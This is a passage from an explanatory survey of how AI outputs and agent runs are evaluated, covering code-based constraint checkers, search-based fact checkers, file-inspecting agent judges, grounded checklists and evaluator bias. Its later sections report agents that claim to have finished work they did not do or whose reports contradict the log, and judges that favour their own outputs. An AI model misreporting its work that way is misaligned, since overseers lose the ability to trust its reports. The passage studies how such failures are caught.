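        "150 words": len(words) == 150,
        "three bullets": len(bullets) == 3,
        "no 'free'": banned is None,
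    }
```

The first line of the function collects the words, the second finds lines that start with an asterisk, a round bullet or a hyphen, and the third looks for "free" as a whole word, regardless of capitalization. This avoids the earlier mistakes with asterisks, "FREE" and "freeway".

The check has at least two faults. It counts the time "10:45" as two words, so a notice that a person would count as 150 words comes out at 151. It also misses an italicized "free" if the notice marks italics with underscores, because Python's regular expressions treat an underscore as part of a word. To avoid problems like this, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) removes the marks for bold, italics and headings before it runs its checks, but keeps bullets and tables.

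A program also has to check the right text. The same work asks models to put their answer between two tags and checks only the text between them. Gemini Pro used the tags in 47% of its replies. When the tags are missing, the programs check the whole reply, so an opening such as "Here is your notice" would add four words to the count.

Code also cannot determine what the council meant by "150 words". The function above accepts only a count of exactly 150. The evaluation rules in *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) accept "about N words" if the count is within 10% of N, which would allow 135 to 165. Su and colleagues wrote a test instruction for NSVIF with a target of "around 540 words" and a tolerance of only 10 words. A text of 500 words would fail that test but pass under the 10% rule.

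Capable models have been able to write ordinary checks of this sort for some time. In *Divide-Verify-Refine*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a program to check each of 21 types of constraint, and 20 of the programs worked. The one that checked for a title made a mistake when the title was blank. Three small models that tried to verify constraints by reading were right only 53% to 57% of the time, which is close to guessing.

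Zhang and colleagues therefore stored the programs and let small models choose among them. This was easier than checking by reading, but the models still made mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B chose exactly the right set of programs for 62% of instructions, and the 70B version did so for 86%. At least 93% of the programs each model chose were correct choices, so the more common mistake was leaving one out. When a program is left out, its constraint goes unchecked and passes by default.

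### From a request to a formula

A stored set of programs covers only the constraints that someone foresaw. NSVIF writes new checks for each request. Applied to the eclipse notice, it would work as follows:

1. A model lists the constraints and writes a formula for the logic that joins them. With $L$ for length, $B$ for bullets, $F$ for the absence of "free", $P$ for politeness and $D$ for the date, the formula is $L \land B \land F \land P \land D$, where $\land$ means "and". If the council also wants advice about bad weather for outdoor sites, the model adds $O \rightarrow W$, "if outdoors, then weather advice".
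2. The model decides for each constraint whether code can test it. Length, bullets and the banned word should go to code, and politeness to a judge.
3. For each constraint, the model writes a short plan and then either a Python program or a yes/no question for the judge.
4. The system runs the programs and asks the questions. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. After that, a judge assesses the constraint by reading.
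5. Z3, a widely used solver, combines the results according to the formula and returns a verdict. The system also reports which constraint failed and includes the program or the judge's reasoning.

Once each constraint has a value of true or false, the solver only has to evaluate the formula, which a line of ordinary code could also do. Using the solver matters because the language model no longer has to combine the verdicts, a step that GPT-4.1 often got wrong.

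To test the method, Su and colleagues built VIFBench, a set of 820 English writing tasks with two to ten constraints each. GPT-4.1 wrote one output per task; 391 outputs meet every constraint and 429 violate at least one. The table compares five evaluators, all using GPT-4.1. F1 is calculated with "complies" as the positive class.

| Evaluator | False passes (of 429) | False fails (of 391) | F1 |
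|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 (81%) | 2 (0.5%) | 69.1% |
| Judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 (10%) | 173 (44%) | 67.1% |
| Judge that debates in three roles | 117 (27%) | 60 (15%) | 78.9% |
| NSVIF without code | 81 (19%) | 49 (13%) | 84.0% |
| NSVIF | 23 (5%) | 18 (5%) | 94.8% |

The plain judge's F1 of 69.1% was only 4.5 points above the 64.6% that a program would get by passing every output. Its replies averaged seven tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. NSVIF without code wrote about 820 tokens per output, so the rise in F1 from 69.1% to 84.0% combines the effects of separate constraints, the solver and more reasoning. More reasoning was not enough by itself, since the judge with the optimised prompt wrote about 1,500 tokens per output and still rejected 44% of the compliant ones.

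The increase from 84.0% to 94.8% is better evidence that code helps, since both versions use the formula and the solver. But full NSVIF processed about 159,000 input tokens per output, more than a hundred times as many as the version without code.

The benchmark also suits checking with code unusually well. To produce a violating output, the researchers removed from the instruction one constraint that code can check, had GPT-4.1 follow the shortened version, and judged the result against the original. Programs labeled the outputs for these constraints. People checked tone and topic in only a 10% sample of the outputs. The low false-pass rate therefore shows that NSVIF catches wrong lengths and missing keywords, but it is little evidence of whether NSVIF would detect a rude tone.

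F1 also rose from 71.6% to 94.8% with Qwen3-Max and from 71.2% to 93.2% with DeepSeek-V3.1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the highest F1 as a plain judge (76.9%) but gained the least of the models that improved, reaching 83.9%. It often marked outputs as violating constraints on meaning that they actually met, and code could not correct these errors.

### Errors that remain with generated code

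NSVIF made 41 errors with GPT-4.1, and 24 of them (23 false passes and one false fail) came from the altered copies mentioned at the start. The model had to copy the whole output into the program that checked it. If the eclipse notice has 153 words and the copy loses three, the program counts 150, which is correct for the copy but not for the notice. Storing the output in a file for the program to open would fix this.

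Most of the remaining errors did not involve counting. The judge gave 12 wrong verdicts on constraints about meaning. Four more errors came after the model failed to produce a working program and the judge assessed the constraint instead, and one came from an invented constraint.

A program can also run without errors but test the wrong rule. Many VIFBench instructions exclude titles from the word count. GPT-4o sometimes omitted this exclusion when it listed the constraints, so the resulting program counted the titles too. The system didn't try to repair the program because it hadn't crashed.

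The small model GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 66.6% as a plain judge but 37.3% in NSVIF. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to its tendency to write code for requirements about meaning. For example, a keyword search can fail a text that is on topic but doesn't use the exact word. The published precision and recall imply that false fails rose from about 16 to 295, while false passes fell from about 360 to 28.

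F1 makes the change look worse than it was because it doesn't count the violations the evaluator catches. The share of correct verdicts rose from 54.1% to 60.4%. Neither version would be much use to the council, because the plain judge approved nearly everything and NSVIF rejected three quarters of the compliant outputs.

### Training a judge to use code

NSVIF follows a fixed sequence of steps. Xu and colleagues instead trained a judge, TIR-Judge, to decide for itself when to write a program. At each step $k$, the judge $J$ writes some reasoning $r_k$ and a program $c_k$, and a Python interpreter $I$ returns the result $o_k$:

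$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

Here $x$ is the request with the responses to judge, $s_k$ is the record of everything up to step $k$, and $\oplus$ joins two texts in order. The judge can therefore read the result of one program before it writes the next. If a program counts zero bullets, the judge can reread the notice and find that the bullets are dashes.

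The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, has three parts:

- $R_c$ is 1 if the judge prefers the right response and 0 otherwise.
- $R_f$ is 1 if the reply has the required format. For requests about safety or general helpfulness, it is 1 only if the judge also used no code.
- $R_t$ is 1 if every program ran without errors and the judge ran no more than three.

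The total reward is

$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A correct verdict with clean code and format earns 1, a correct verdict after a program error earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing.

The reward does not depend on whether the program measured the right thing. A judge that counts lines instead of sentences still receives the full reward if it chooses the right response, and a random choice between two responses would be right half the time. Training therefore relies on bad programs leading, over many attempts, to wrong verdicts more often than good programs do.

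Xu and colleagues trained two versions of the judge from Qwen3-8B. They first trained one on about 10,000 examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used code and reached the right verdict. They trained the other on its own successful attempts, favouring short ones and those that ran fewer programs. They then trained both further on about 26,000 examples, including some 3,300 with constraints that programs can verify.

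The most relevant test uses pairs of responses to IFEval prompts. The judge either sees both responses and chooses the better one, or scores each separately. In the second case, the better response should get the higher score.

| Judge | Separate scores, no code | Separate scores, code | Choice from a pair, no code | Choice from a pair, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.2% | 49.8% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
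| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.4% | 34.0% | 58.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| TIR-Judge 8B, own attempts only | – | 77.8% | – | 80.8% |
| TIR-Judge 8B, with Gemini's examples | – | 83.0% | – | 85.7% |

Access to code raised Gemini's accuracy by about nine points in both formats, but it cut Qwen3-8B's from 57.4% to 34.0% when responses were scored separately. That is below the 50% a judge would get by giving every response the same score, since a tie counts as half.

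Xu and colleagues don't explain this fall, and faulty code seems too rare to account for it. For the untrained 8B model, they report error rates of about 5% for syntax and about 1% for formatting. The same model gained slightly from code when it saw both responses at once, so it could write some useful programs. It may have failed to turn the programs' results into a sensible score out of ten, or to give a final score at all.

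After training, the 8B judge scored 83.0%, nearly ten points more than Gemini with code. Part of that lead comes from training on similar constraints. The researchers removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, but the remaining constraints were of the same general kind as those in the test. Training in reasoning without code seems to help less. J1, a 70B judge trained to reason only in text, chose correctly in 67.3% of the pairs, compared with 85.7% for the 8B judge with code.

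The version of TIR-Judge trained on its own attempts was also useful for selecting outputs. With one attempt per prompt, Qwen2.5-32B met all the constraints in 425 of IFEval's 541 prompts. When the 8B judge picked the best of several attempts by comparing them in pairs, that number rose to 465, whereas a 7B judge without code reached 436. When TIR-Judge scored each attempt separately, it reached only 438, possibly because several attempts tied for the top score.

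### Counting within part of a response

The council's constraints apply to the notice as a whole. If the council also asked for at most ten words in each bullet point, a program would have to find the bullets before counting their words. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes such constraints by scope (each bullet), target (the number of words) and range (zero to ten), and compares ways of checking them.

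In their preferred method, a model reads the request, the constraint and the response, then writes a Python function and chooses the passages to run it on. After an interpreter runs the function, the model reads the result together with the response and reports a measurement for every item. For three bullets of 8, 10 and 13 words, it would list each count beside the allowed range of zero to ten, and the response would fail the constraint because the third bullet is too long. The model may override the program's result if it is obviously wrong.

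Two details prevent errors seen in other systems. The model can write "ALL" to pass the entire response to the function, so it doesn't have to copy a long text and risk altering it. The researchers also supply their own functions for counting words and splitting sentences. Without them, generated programs might differ in whether they count "well-known" as one word or two.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on 5,350 human-labeled constraints in responses from six models. The responses violated 1,843 of the constraints, so always answering "met" would be right 65.6% of the time. The table shows accuracy for four methods. In "Code alone", a program written by the model takes the whole response and gives the verdict. In the last two columns, a judge gives the verdict after reading the program's result.

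| Judge model | Reading only | Code alone | Judge with code written before seeing the response | Judge with code written for the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.0% | 79.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.7% | 84.1% | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.3% | 86.0% | 92.2% | 93.5% |

For all three models, judging responses by code alone was less accurate than judging them by reading, even though every constraint in this test was objective. A program can only count items in a format it was written to recognize. In the earlier example of ten titles, one response may number them, another may put them in bold and a third may put each in quotation marks. A reader can recognize the titles in all three, but a program written for numbered titles finds none in the other two.

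Combining reading with running code worked best. For Qwen3-32B, code written for the specific response removed about a third of the errors that the model made by reading. For GPT-OSS-120B, it removed about a sixth, or about 64 errors among the 5,350 constraints. Code that the same model wrote without seeing the response brought no improvement. The stronger model made fewer reading errors for code to correct, so newer models may gain even less on constraints like these.

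The ranking test from IF-RewardBench gave a similar result, although it also includes constraints on style and meaning. GPT-OSS-120B's rank correlation with the human labels was 0.512 when it only read the outputs, 0.388 when it used only code, and 0.558 when it did both. The combined method takes more work because the model writes a program and then makes a separate judgment for each constraint. When the researchers used this method to score outputs during training, 24 of their 32 processors ran the judge.

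### When code helps and when it does harm

To separate the effect of code from the effect of training, Xu and colleagues trained judges on the same data with and without the ability to run programs. The judges that could run code were more accurate on reasoning and instruction following but slightly worse on ordinary conversation and safety. Code is therefore worth using to check counts, order, exact wording and calculations, and it helps most when the judge counts poorly but programs competently.

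Code adds little when the constraint depends on meaning. On a second instruction-following test, which includes many constraints that a program can't verify, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly in 69.3% of pairs without code and 68.5% with it. Code also adds little when the evaluator checks whether the eclipse notice is polite. It can check the date in the notice only if someone has supplied the right one; otherwise the evaluator needs a search tool.

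On some tasks, the option to run code can lower an evaluator's accuracy. Gemini's accuracy on ordinary conversations in RewardBench fell from 95.0% to 90.9% when it could run programs. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to a limit on program runs. The model sometimes kept writing programs until it reached the limit, and in some cases never finished properly. A developer can avoid this by using code only for constraints that are clearly countable. The benchmark *LIFT* assigns constraints in advance to either a fixed program, which checks requirements such as using the word "cards" three to six times, or a judge without code, which handles content, lists and tables.

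A faulty program does less harm when the outputs are far from the limit. Zhang and colleagues had a model revise its responses using feedback from a word counter, which they deliberately made wrong in some tests. With a correct counter, 88.0% of responses met limits such as "less than 60 words", compared with 68.2% without revision. With a counter that was always off by ten words, 84.3% still met them, probably because many responses were well clear of the limit.

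Sentence limits were much tighter, between three and five. A correct counter raised compliance from 56.3% to 74.5%, but one off by one sentence reached only 64.7%, and one off by four gave no real improvement. The council requires exactly 150 words, so miscounting "10:45" changes the verdict on an otherwise correct notice. The program will also repeat that mistake on every notice that gives a time in this form. Before using a generated check on thousands of outputs, a developer should test it on a few with known counts, including some with times, hyphens and unusual formatting.

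## Experiments with evaluators that search, use specialist software or inspect files

Many constraints, like the date in the eclipse notice, can only be checked with evidence outside the text. An evaluator needs software to calculate whether a molecule has the electric charge a biologist requested. To check that an AI agent consulted a bank account before writing a report, it needs a record of what the agent did. The evaluator has to gather this evidence before it can judge the output, and many of its errors happen at that stage.

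### Searching for each claim

Suppose the council requires every statement in its notice to be true. A search-based evaluator would typically check this in five steps:

1. A model splits the notice into claims that each state one fact. "The total eclipse on 2 August begins at 10:45 and lasts over four minutes" contains three: the date, the starting time and the duration.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It lasts over four minutes" has to name the eclipse and the town.
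3. The model writes a query for each claim, and a search engine returns extracts from web pages.
4. A model reads the extracts and decides whether they support the claim.
5. A program combines the verdicts. For the council, one false claim is enough to fail the notice.

The best-known early version is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE agreed with paid human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. The 72% figure therefore understated SAFE's accuracy, although this check did not cover claims that SAFE and the raters had both misjudged.

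Researchers usually want a score for the whole response. If the search supports $S$ of $T$ claims, and $K$ is the number of supported facts a good response should contain, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

A notice with six supported claims out of eight has a precision $P$ of 0.75. With $K$ = 20, its recall is 0.3 and its score is only 0.43, mostly because it is short. This score suits an encyclopedia article better than a notice limited to 150 words.

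Models split text into claims fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers inspected 410 extracted claims. One claim misrepresented the original text, 13 needed context to make sense, and the model had missed three others. However, the list of claims can change between runs. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) ran a later system called VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them.

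The search causes more serious errors. VeriScore checks each claim against ten search results, and if those results don't support a true claim, it gets the same label as a false one. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted. Among the claims on which they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

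These rates allow a rough estimate of VeriScore's errors on biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, in which it accepted 12.0 of 27.6 claims on average. By this estimate, about 17 of the 27.6 should have been accepted, and VeriScore wrongly rejected about a third of those and wrongly accepted about 3% of the rest. The estimate leaves out claims on which the researchers disagreed, but it suggests that VeriScore mostly errs by rejecting true claims, whereas judges that only read usually miss violations more often. VeriScore could easily reject a true statement in the eclipse notice, such as "The viewing site is behind the library", if no web page mentions it.

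The choice of source also affects the scores. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. *FactAlign* (2024) had reported that replacing Google with Wikipedia made little difference to SAFE, citing correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. But these correlations could be high even if one source consistently supported fewer claims, so they don't show that the scores stayed at the same level.

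*ElementCheck* (2026) describes a system called FaStFact that retrieves larger parts of documents because short search extracts often leave out the evidence. FaStFact also skips some searches when a model is already confident about a claim. This saves money, but it brings back the risk that the model relies on a false memory.

An evaluator could judge every claim correctly and still not answer the council's question. VeriScore credits true claims even if they are irrelevant to the request, so a notice could score higher on precision by adding unrelated facts. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general requests. Those drops are probably too large, because only 55% of the claims the filter removed were irrelevant.

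### Adding search and code to an ordinary judge

Search-based checkers assess claims, but developers often want to know which of two responses is better. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave a judge three tools for this comparison: a fact checker adapted from SAFE, a code interpreter, and a version of the interpreter for checking mathematics. A model first answers questions about each response to determine which tools could help. It then runs those tools and uses their results to choose the better response. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge chooses instead.

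For the factual test, the researchers generated 100 pairs of similar answers and inserted one to three errors into one answer of each pair. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the tower has nine storeys in one text and eight in the other. The programming test paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the right response with a short prompt that only asked it to pick the better text, and with a detailed prompt that also asked it to write its own answer for comparison.

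| Response pairs | Prompt of the ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Short | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Short | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

On factual answers, the detailed prompt alone added 15 points, and the tools added only two more. The prompt barely affects the results with tools because the ordinary judge rarely decides (about 2% of the time on these pairs). When human raters did not call a tie, they chose the answer without inserted errors 77% of the time, so people also find it hard to notice a changed number in a long text.

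Tools helped most with programming. Without them, all the judges tested, including one that used GPT-3.5, preferred the failed solution more often than the correct one. Running a program on a few inputs can reveal that it fails even when the code looks convincing.

The results on mathematics were mixed. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judge with tools was right only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better. Code can correct arithmetic, but it probably can't help a model that has misunderstood the problem.

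Tools did not generally improve accuracy on ordinary conversation and safety requests. Accuracy fell by up to two points with the GPT-4-class judges, even though the system skipped the tools in 74% of these cases. It fell by up to nine points on simple programming tasks, where the ordinary judges were already right more than 97% of the time.

Findeis and colleagues also inspected 30 conversation and safety cases in which the judge had used tools and chosen wrongly. In nine, it had used the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked two answers to a harmful request and preferred the more accurate one, although the correct choice was the refusal. In 18, the judge was wrong with or without tools.

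Giving GPT-4o access to search and code without the step that selects tools produced no notable improvement on any of the four datasets. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o also gave many replies from which a program could not extract a verdict. These results come from older models, and newer ones need less guidance to use a tool.

### Judges with antibody software

By late 2026, leading models could use specialist software almost without error when a constraint specified exactly what to measure. *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nanobodies, small antibodies made of a single protein domain. In each of ten tasks, an agent changes some of the amino acids in a starting nanobody while meeting three or four compulsory constraints. One task requires two new cysteines, amino acids that can bond to each other, with their sulphur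 atoms 1.8 to 2.5 ångströms apart in the predicted structure. Another requires the changes to bring the molecule's isoelectric point (the acidity at which it has no net charge) into the range 7.5 to 9.0 if it starts outside that range.

The judges had software to number the positions in a sequence, predict how the protein folds, measure which parts are exposed and calculate the isoelectric point. Their prompt required them to copy out each constraint before judging it and to support each verdict with a number from a tool. Fixed programs supplied the reference labels. Each judge had to give 1,900 verdicts across ten tasks, with five starting molecules per task and ten designs per molecule.

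All six judges caught every violation among the constraints they gave verdicts on. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra also raised no false alarms. GPT-5.6 Luna had a precision of 94.6%, so about one in 18 of the violations it reported was not real. Only Sonnet 5 refused to judge any cases. It refused 12% of them, which left 228 constraints without a verdict. The researchers excluded refusals from recall and precision, but a developer using such a judge has to decide how to handle them, because counting a refusal as a pass would let unchecked molecules through.

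The researchers also counted the tool calls beyond those the fixed programs needed. Most judges made few extra calls. Some requested a result they already had, some sent sequences one at a time when a single call could have handled them all, and some used a tool the task did not require. These extra calls did not change any correct verdicts, but they add delay when the tool is slow.

Every judge in the experiment had tools, so the results don't show how much the software improved the verdicts. The agents that designed the molecules offer indirect evidence. Without tools or earlier results to learn from, they met all the constraints in 73% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. With tools, they did so in 98% to 100%. Models evidently have trouble working out these properties from the sequence alone.

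The tools could measure every constraint, and agreement with the fixed programs shows only that the judges used the tools correctly. If the structure prediction is wrong, the two cysteines may pass both the judge's and the program's checks but fail to bond in a real molecule.

### Opening the files an agent leaves behind

Agents produce files as well as text, and an agent may report that it has finished when a file is missing. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built an early evaluator that maps a project's files, finds and reads those relevant to a requirement, and judges whether the requirement is met. They gave three coding systems 55 tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task was to create images at 1080p with the word "FUTURE" hidden in them and save them in a particular folder.

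Three experts judged all the work separately, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The table shows how often each kind of verdict matched that consensus when the evaluators had no detailed log of the agents' actions. The last column is the score of a program that marks every requirement as violated.

| Coding system judged | LLM judge | Agent-as-a-Judge | Average expert before the debate | Always "violated" |
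|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% | 55.2% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% | 57.1% |

The plain judge was barely better than the program on OpenHands, while the evaluator that opened files did better than the average expert. A test of that evaluator's parts on OpenHands explains why. Asking a model for a verdict with no other component gave 65.0% agreement. Adding the map of files raised this to 76.0%, then reading files raised it to 82.2%, and locating the relevant ones raised it to 90.4%. A memory of earlier verdicts made the results worse, because one mistake could lead to others.

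The full evaluation cost $30.58 and took about two hours. The plain judge cost $29.63 and took 11 minutes, so selecting files added a lot of time but little cost. The experts needed 86.5 hours, including the debate.

These results did not carry over to a different kind of work. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, ran Agent-as-a-Judge on records of a personal assistant that handled tasks such as auditing someone's subscriptions. Even with the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator's F1 on violations was 0.52, compared with about 0.46 for a program that marks everything as violated. Zhuge and colleagues had designed Agent-as-a-Judge for code, where finding the right file solves much of the problem.

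### Checklists tied to the task and its tests

An evaluator can inspect every file correctly and still check for something nobody requested. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) reduces this risk by requiring each checklist item to include an exact quotation from the task. A program rejects any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the task. If a model added a warning about eye damage to the council's checklist, it would have no sentence to quote. A model can still misread the sentence it quotes or leave out another requirement.

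Each checklist item also includes how an evaluator can check it. Of 713 items for 87 agent tasks, 82.3% correspond to an existing automatic test, and another 14.9% could have one if someone wrote it. The remaining 2.8% need a model's judgment. The model that writes the checklist never sees an agent's work, so it can't adjust the requirements to suit a particular result.

A second model then reads the log of an agent's run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". It may use only file contents and tool results shown in the log as evidence, and must ignore the agent's own claims. The score is the share of decided items marked "yes":

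$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{items marked "yes"}}{\text{items marked "yes"} + \text{items marked "no"}}$$

Qin, Yin and Wang compared these scores with the results of the benchmark's official tests. The probability that a passing run had a higher checklist score than a failing one was 0.689, counting ties as half. For a single overall score from the same judge, the probability was 0.619. On identical runs, the estimated difference between the two methods was 0.056 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.118), so the checklist's advantage is likely but not certain.

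The checklist also agreed with annotators' preferences between runs more often than the overall score did, in 73% of comparable pairs versus 61%. TICK, an older checklist method, reached 69%, so most of the gain over the overall score may come from using a checklist, with less from the quotations and links to tests.

### Missing evidence

A log may not show whether an agent met a requirement, and the rule for scoring such cases can change the result. Suppose a run has ten requirements, and the log shows that two were met but leaves eight undecided. The formula excludes undecided items, so it gives 2/2, a perfect score. Counting them as violations would give 0.2. Neither number describes the run well, so Qin, Yin and Wang also report the share of items that the judge could decide, which is 20% in this example.

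Counting every abstention as a violation widened the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445, probably because failed runs leave less evidence. Both figures include credit for the official result. The researchers still kept abstentions separate, because this rule would penalize an agent that did the work without displaying the file afterwards.

The log sometimes doesn't contain enough information to tell success from failure. On SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, the judge abstained on 42% of items and gave the same score to both repairs in 58 of 74 pairs of successful and failed repairs. In one pair, both repairs met every requirement stated in the task, and only the official tests showed that one had failed. People using only the logs had similar trouble on the main benchmark, rating successful runs at 8.9 out of 10 and failed ones at 7.9.

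Judges also sometimes accept evidence that doesn't support the requirement. In 218 items marked "yes", Qin, Yin and Wang replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible wrong value. The judge changed its verdict to "no" in 73.5% of cases and to either "no" or "abstain" in 78.1%. It still marked the requirement as met in the other 21.9%.

Evaluators of agents that operate a computer face a related problem, because the screen that shows whether the agent succeeded may appear long before the end of the run. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the nearest park. Its answer sounded right, but a map displayed 18 steps earlier showed a closer park. In another case, an agent made three recordings when the user had asked for one video. Two other judges passed the run, and the evaluator found the mistake only by reading the device's list of media files.

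*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* handles long runs by selecting the most relevant screenshots for each requirement. Its evaluator wrongly passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 45% for the older judge WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge. Some of the improvement may come from the underlying model, since the new evaluator used GPT-5.2 and the older ones used GPT-4o and o4-mini. The new evaluator also marks the agent's conduct separately from the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the shop requires a login gets credit for its work, even though the user didn't get the product.

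### Comparing the agent's account with the record

Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron, an evaluator that checks both an agent's actions and its final files, because each can look correct while contradicting the other. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a savings report, and the assistant replies that it has done so. The saved report puts Amazon purchases at $1,147. An evaluator that read only the report would miss the error, because the bank data showing $1,832.48 is in the log.

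Sauron first groups requirements that are likely to need the same evidence. One model investigates each group, requests small parts of the log or files, and proposes claims with an exact location for each. A program checks stored values directly. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, which keeps the first model's reasoning from influencing it. The last step accepts a verdict only if the confirmed claims support it.

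Sanayei and colleagues tested whether evaluators notice failures by creating 637 pairs of runs. Each pair had one clean run and one with an inserted fault, such as a false report of success. All the evaluators used GPT-5.6 Sol. Gandalf, the evaluator from *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, normally inspects files without the log, and Autorubric normally reads only the agent's final response.

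| Evaluator | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf, with the full log | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | $0.07 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |

Access to the log helped evaluators a lot, but results also depended on how they used it. In tests for contradictions between the agent's claims and the files, Autorubric with the full log flagged nearly every clean run and almost none of the faulty ones. Sauron's developers designed this test and inserted the faults themselves, so Sauron's lead may be smaller on naturally occurring faults.

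Sauron's lead was indeed smaller on 2,586 requirements from real runs of the personal assistant, where its F1 on violations was 0.96 and Gandalf's was 0.92. The full evaluation cost $298 with Sauron, about 12 cents per requirement, and $388 with Gandalf. Autorubric cost $76, but its F1 was 0.65.

In a smaller test, confirming each claim before using it raised F1 by 0.03 and accounted for 40% of the cost. Giving the investigator the whole log at once raised F1 by another 0.01 but tripled the cost. Investigating each requirement separately cost 63% more and was no more accurate.

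Sauron also marks a requirement as violated if it uses up its budget before it can decide. This rule rarely mattered here. Sauron disagreed with the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 requirements, and all but three of the disagreements were about what the requirement meant, not what the evidence showed. In 34 of them, Sauron failed the agent over the literal wording or a single clause when people thought the requirement was met overall. A better search of the files would not settle those cases, because someone first has to decide how strictly to read the request.

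## Experiments on bias in the evaluator

An evaluator with a correct checklist and all the evidence it needs may still judge a notice differently depending on which model wrote it, how polished it looks, or where it appears in the prompt. These features don't affect whether the notice meets a requirement such as giving the right date. An evaluator is biased if an irrelevant feature like these consistently shifts its verdicts in one direction.

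Researchers can test for bias by changing a feature that should not affect the verdict and counting how many verdicts change. This requires no reference labels, but some verdicts change even when the judge receives the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtracted the rate of change under repetition and called the remainder the *excess*. If swapping the order of two responses changes 9% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the excess is 5 percentage points. They ran twelve tests on seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026, and on eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

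It is hard to change one feature of a text without changing its quality. An angry version of the eclipse notice may also be less clear, so a judge that rates it lower isn't necessarily biased. Researchers can't change which model wrote an output without changing the output itself, so they compare the judge's error rates on outputs from different models, which does require reference labels.

### Preference for the judge's own outputs

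*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to be more lenient with its own outputs than with those of other models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it in per-constraint verdicts. Twelve models from 2025 wrote outputs, and each then judged all the outputs, including its own. The measure is a ratio of false-pass rates:

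$$\text{ratio} = \frac{m_{\text{own}}}{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{G \in U} m_G}$$

Here $m_{\text{own}}$ is the judge's rate on its own outputs, and $m_G$ is its rate on outputs from model $G$. The set $U$ contains the models from other families, so a GPT judge's rate on other GPT models doesn't affect the ratio. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Programs produced the labels for two of the benchmarks. On IFEval, the judge decided whether a response followed each instruction. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge decided whether a solution would pass each hidden test. The table shows some of the results.

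| Benchmark and judge | Accuracy | False passes, own outputs | False passes, unrelated models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
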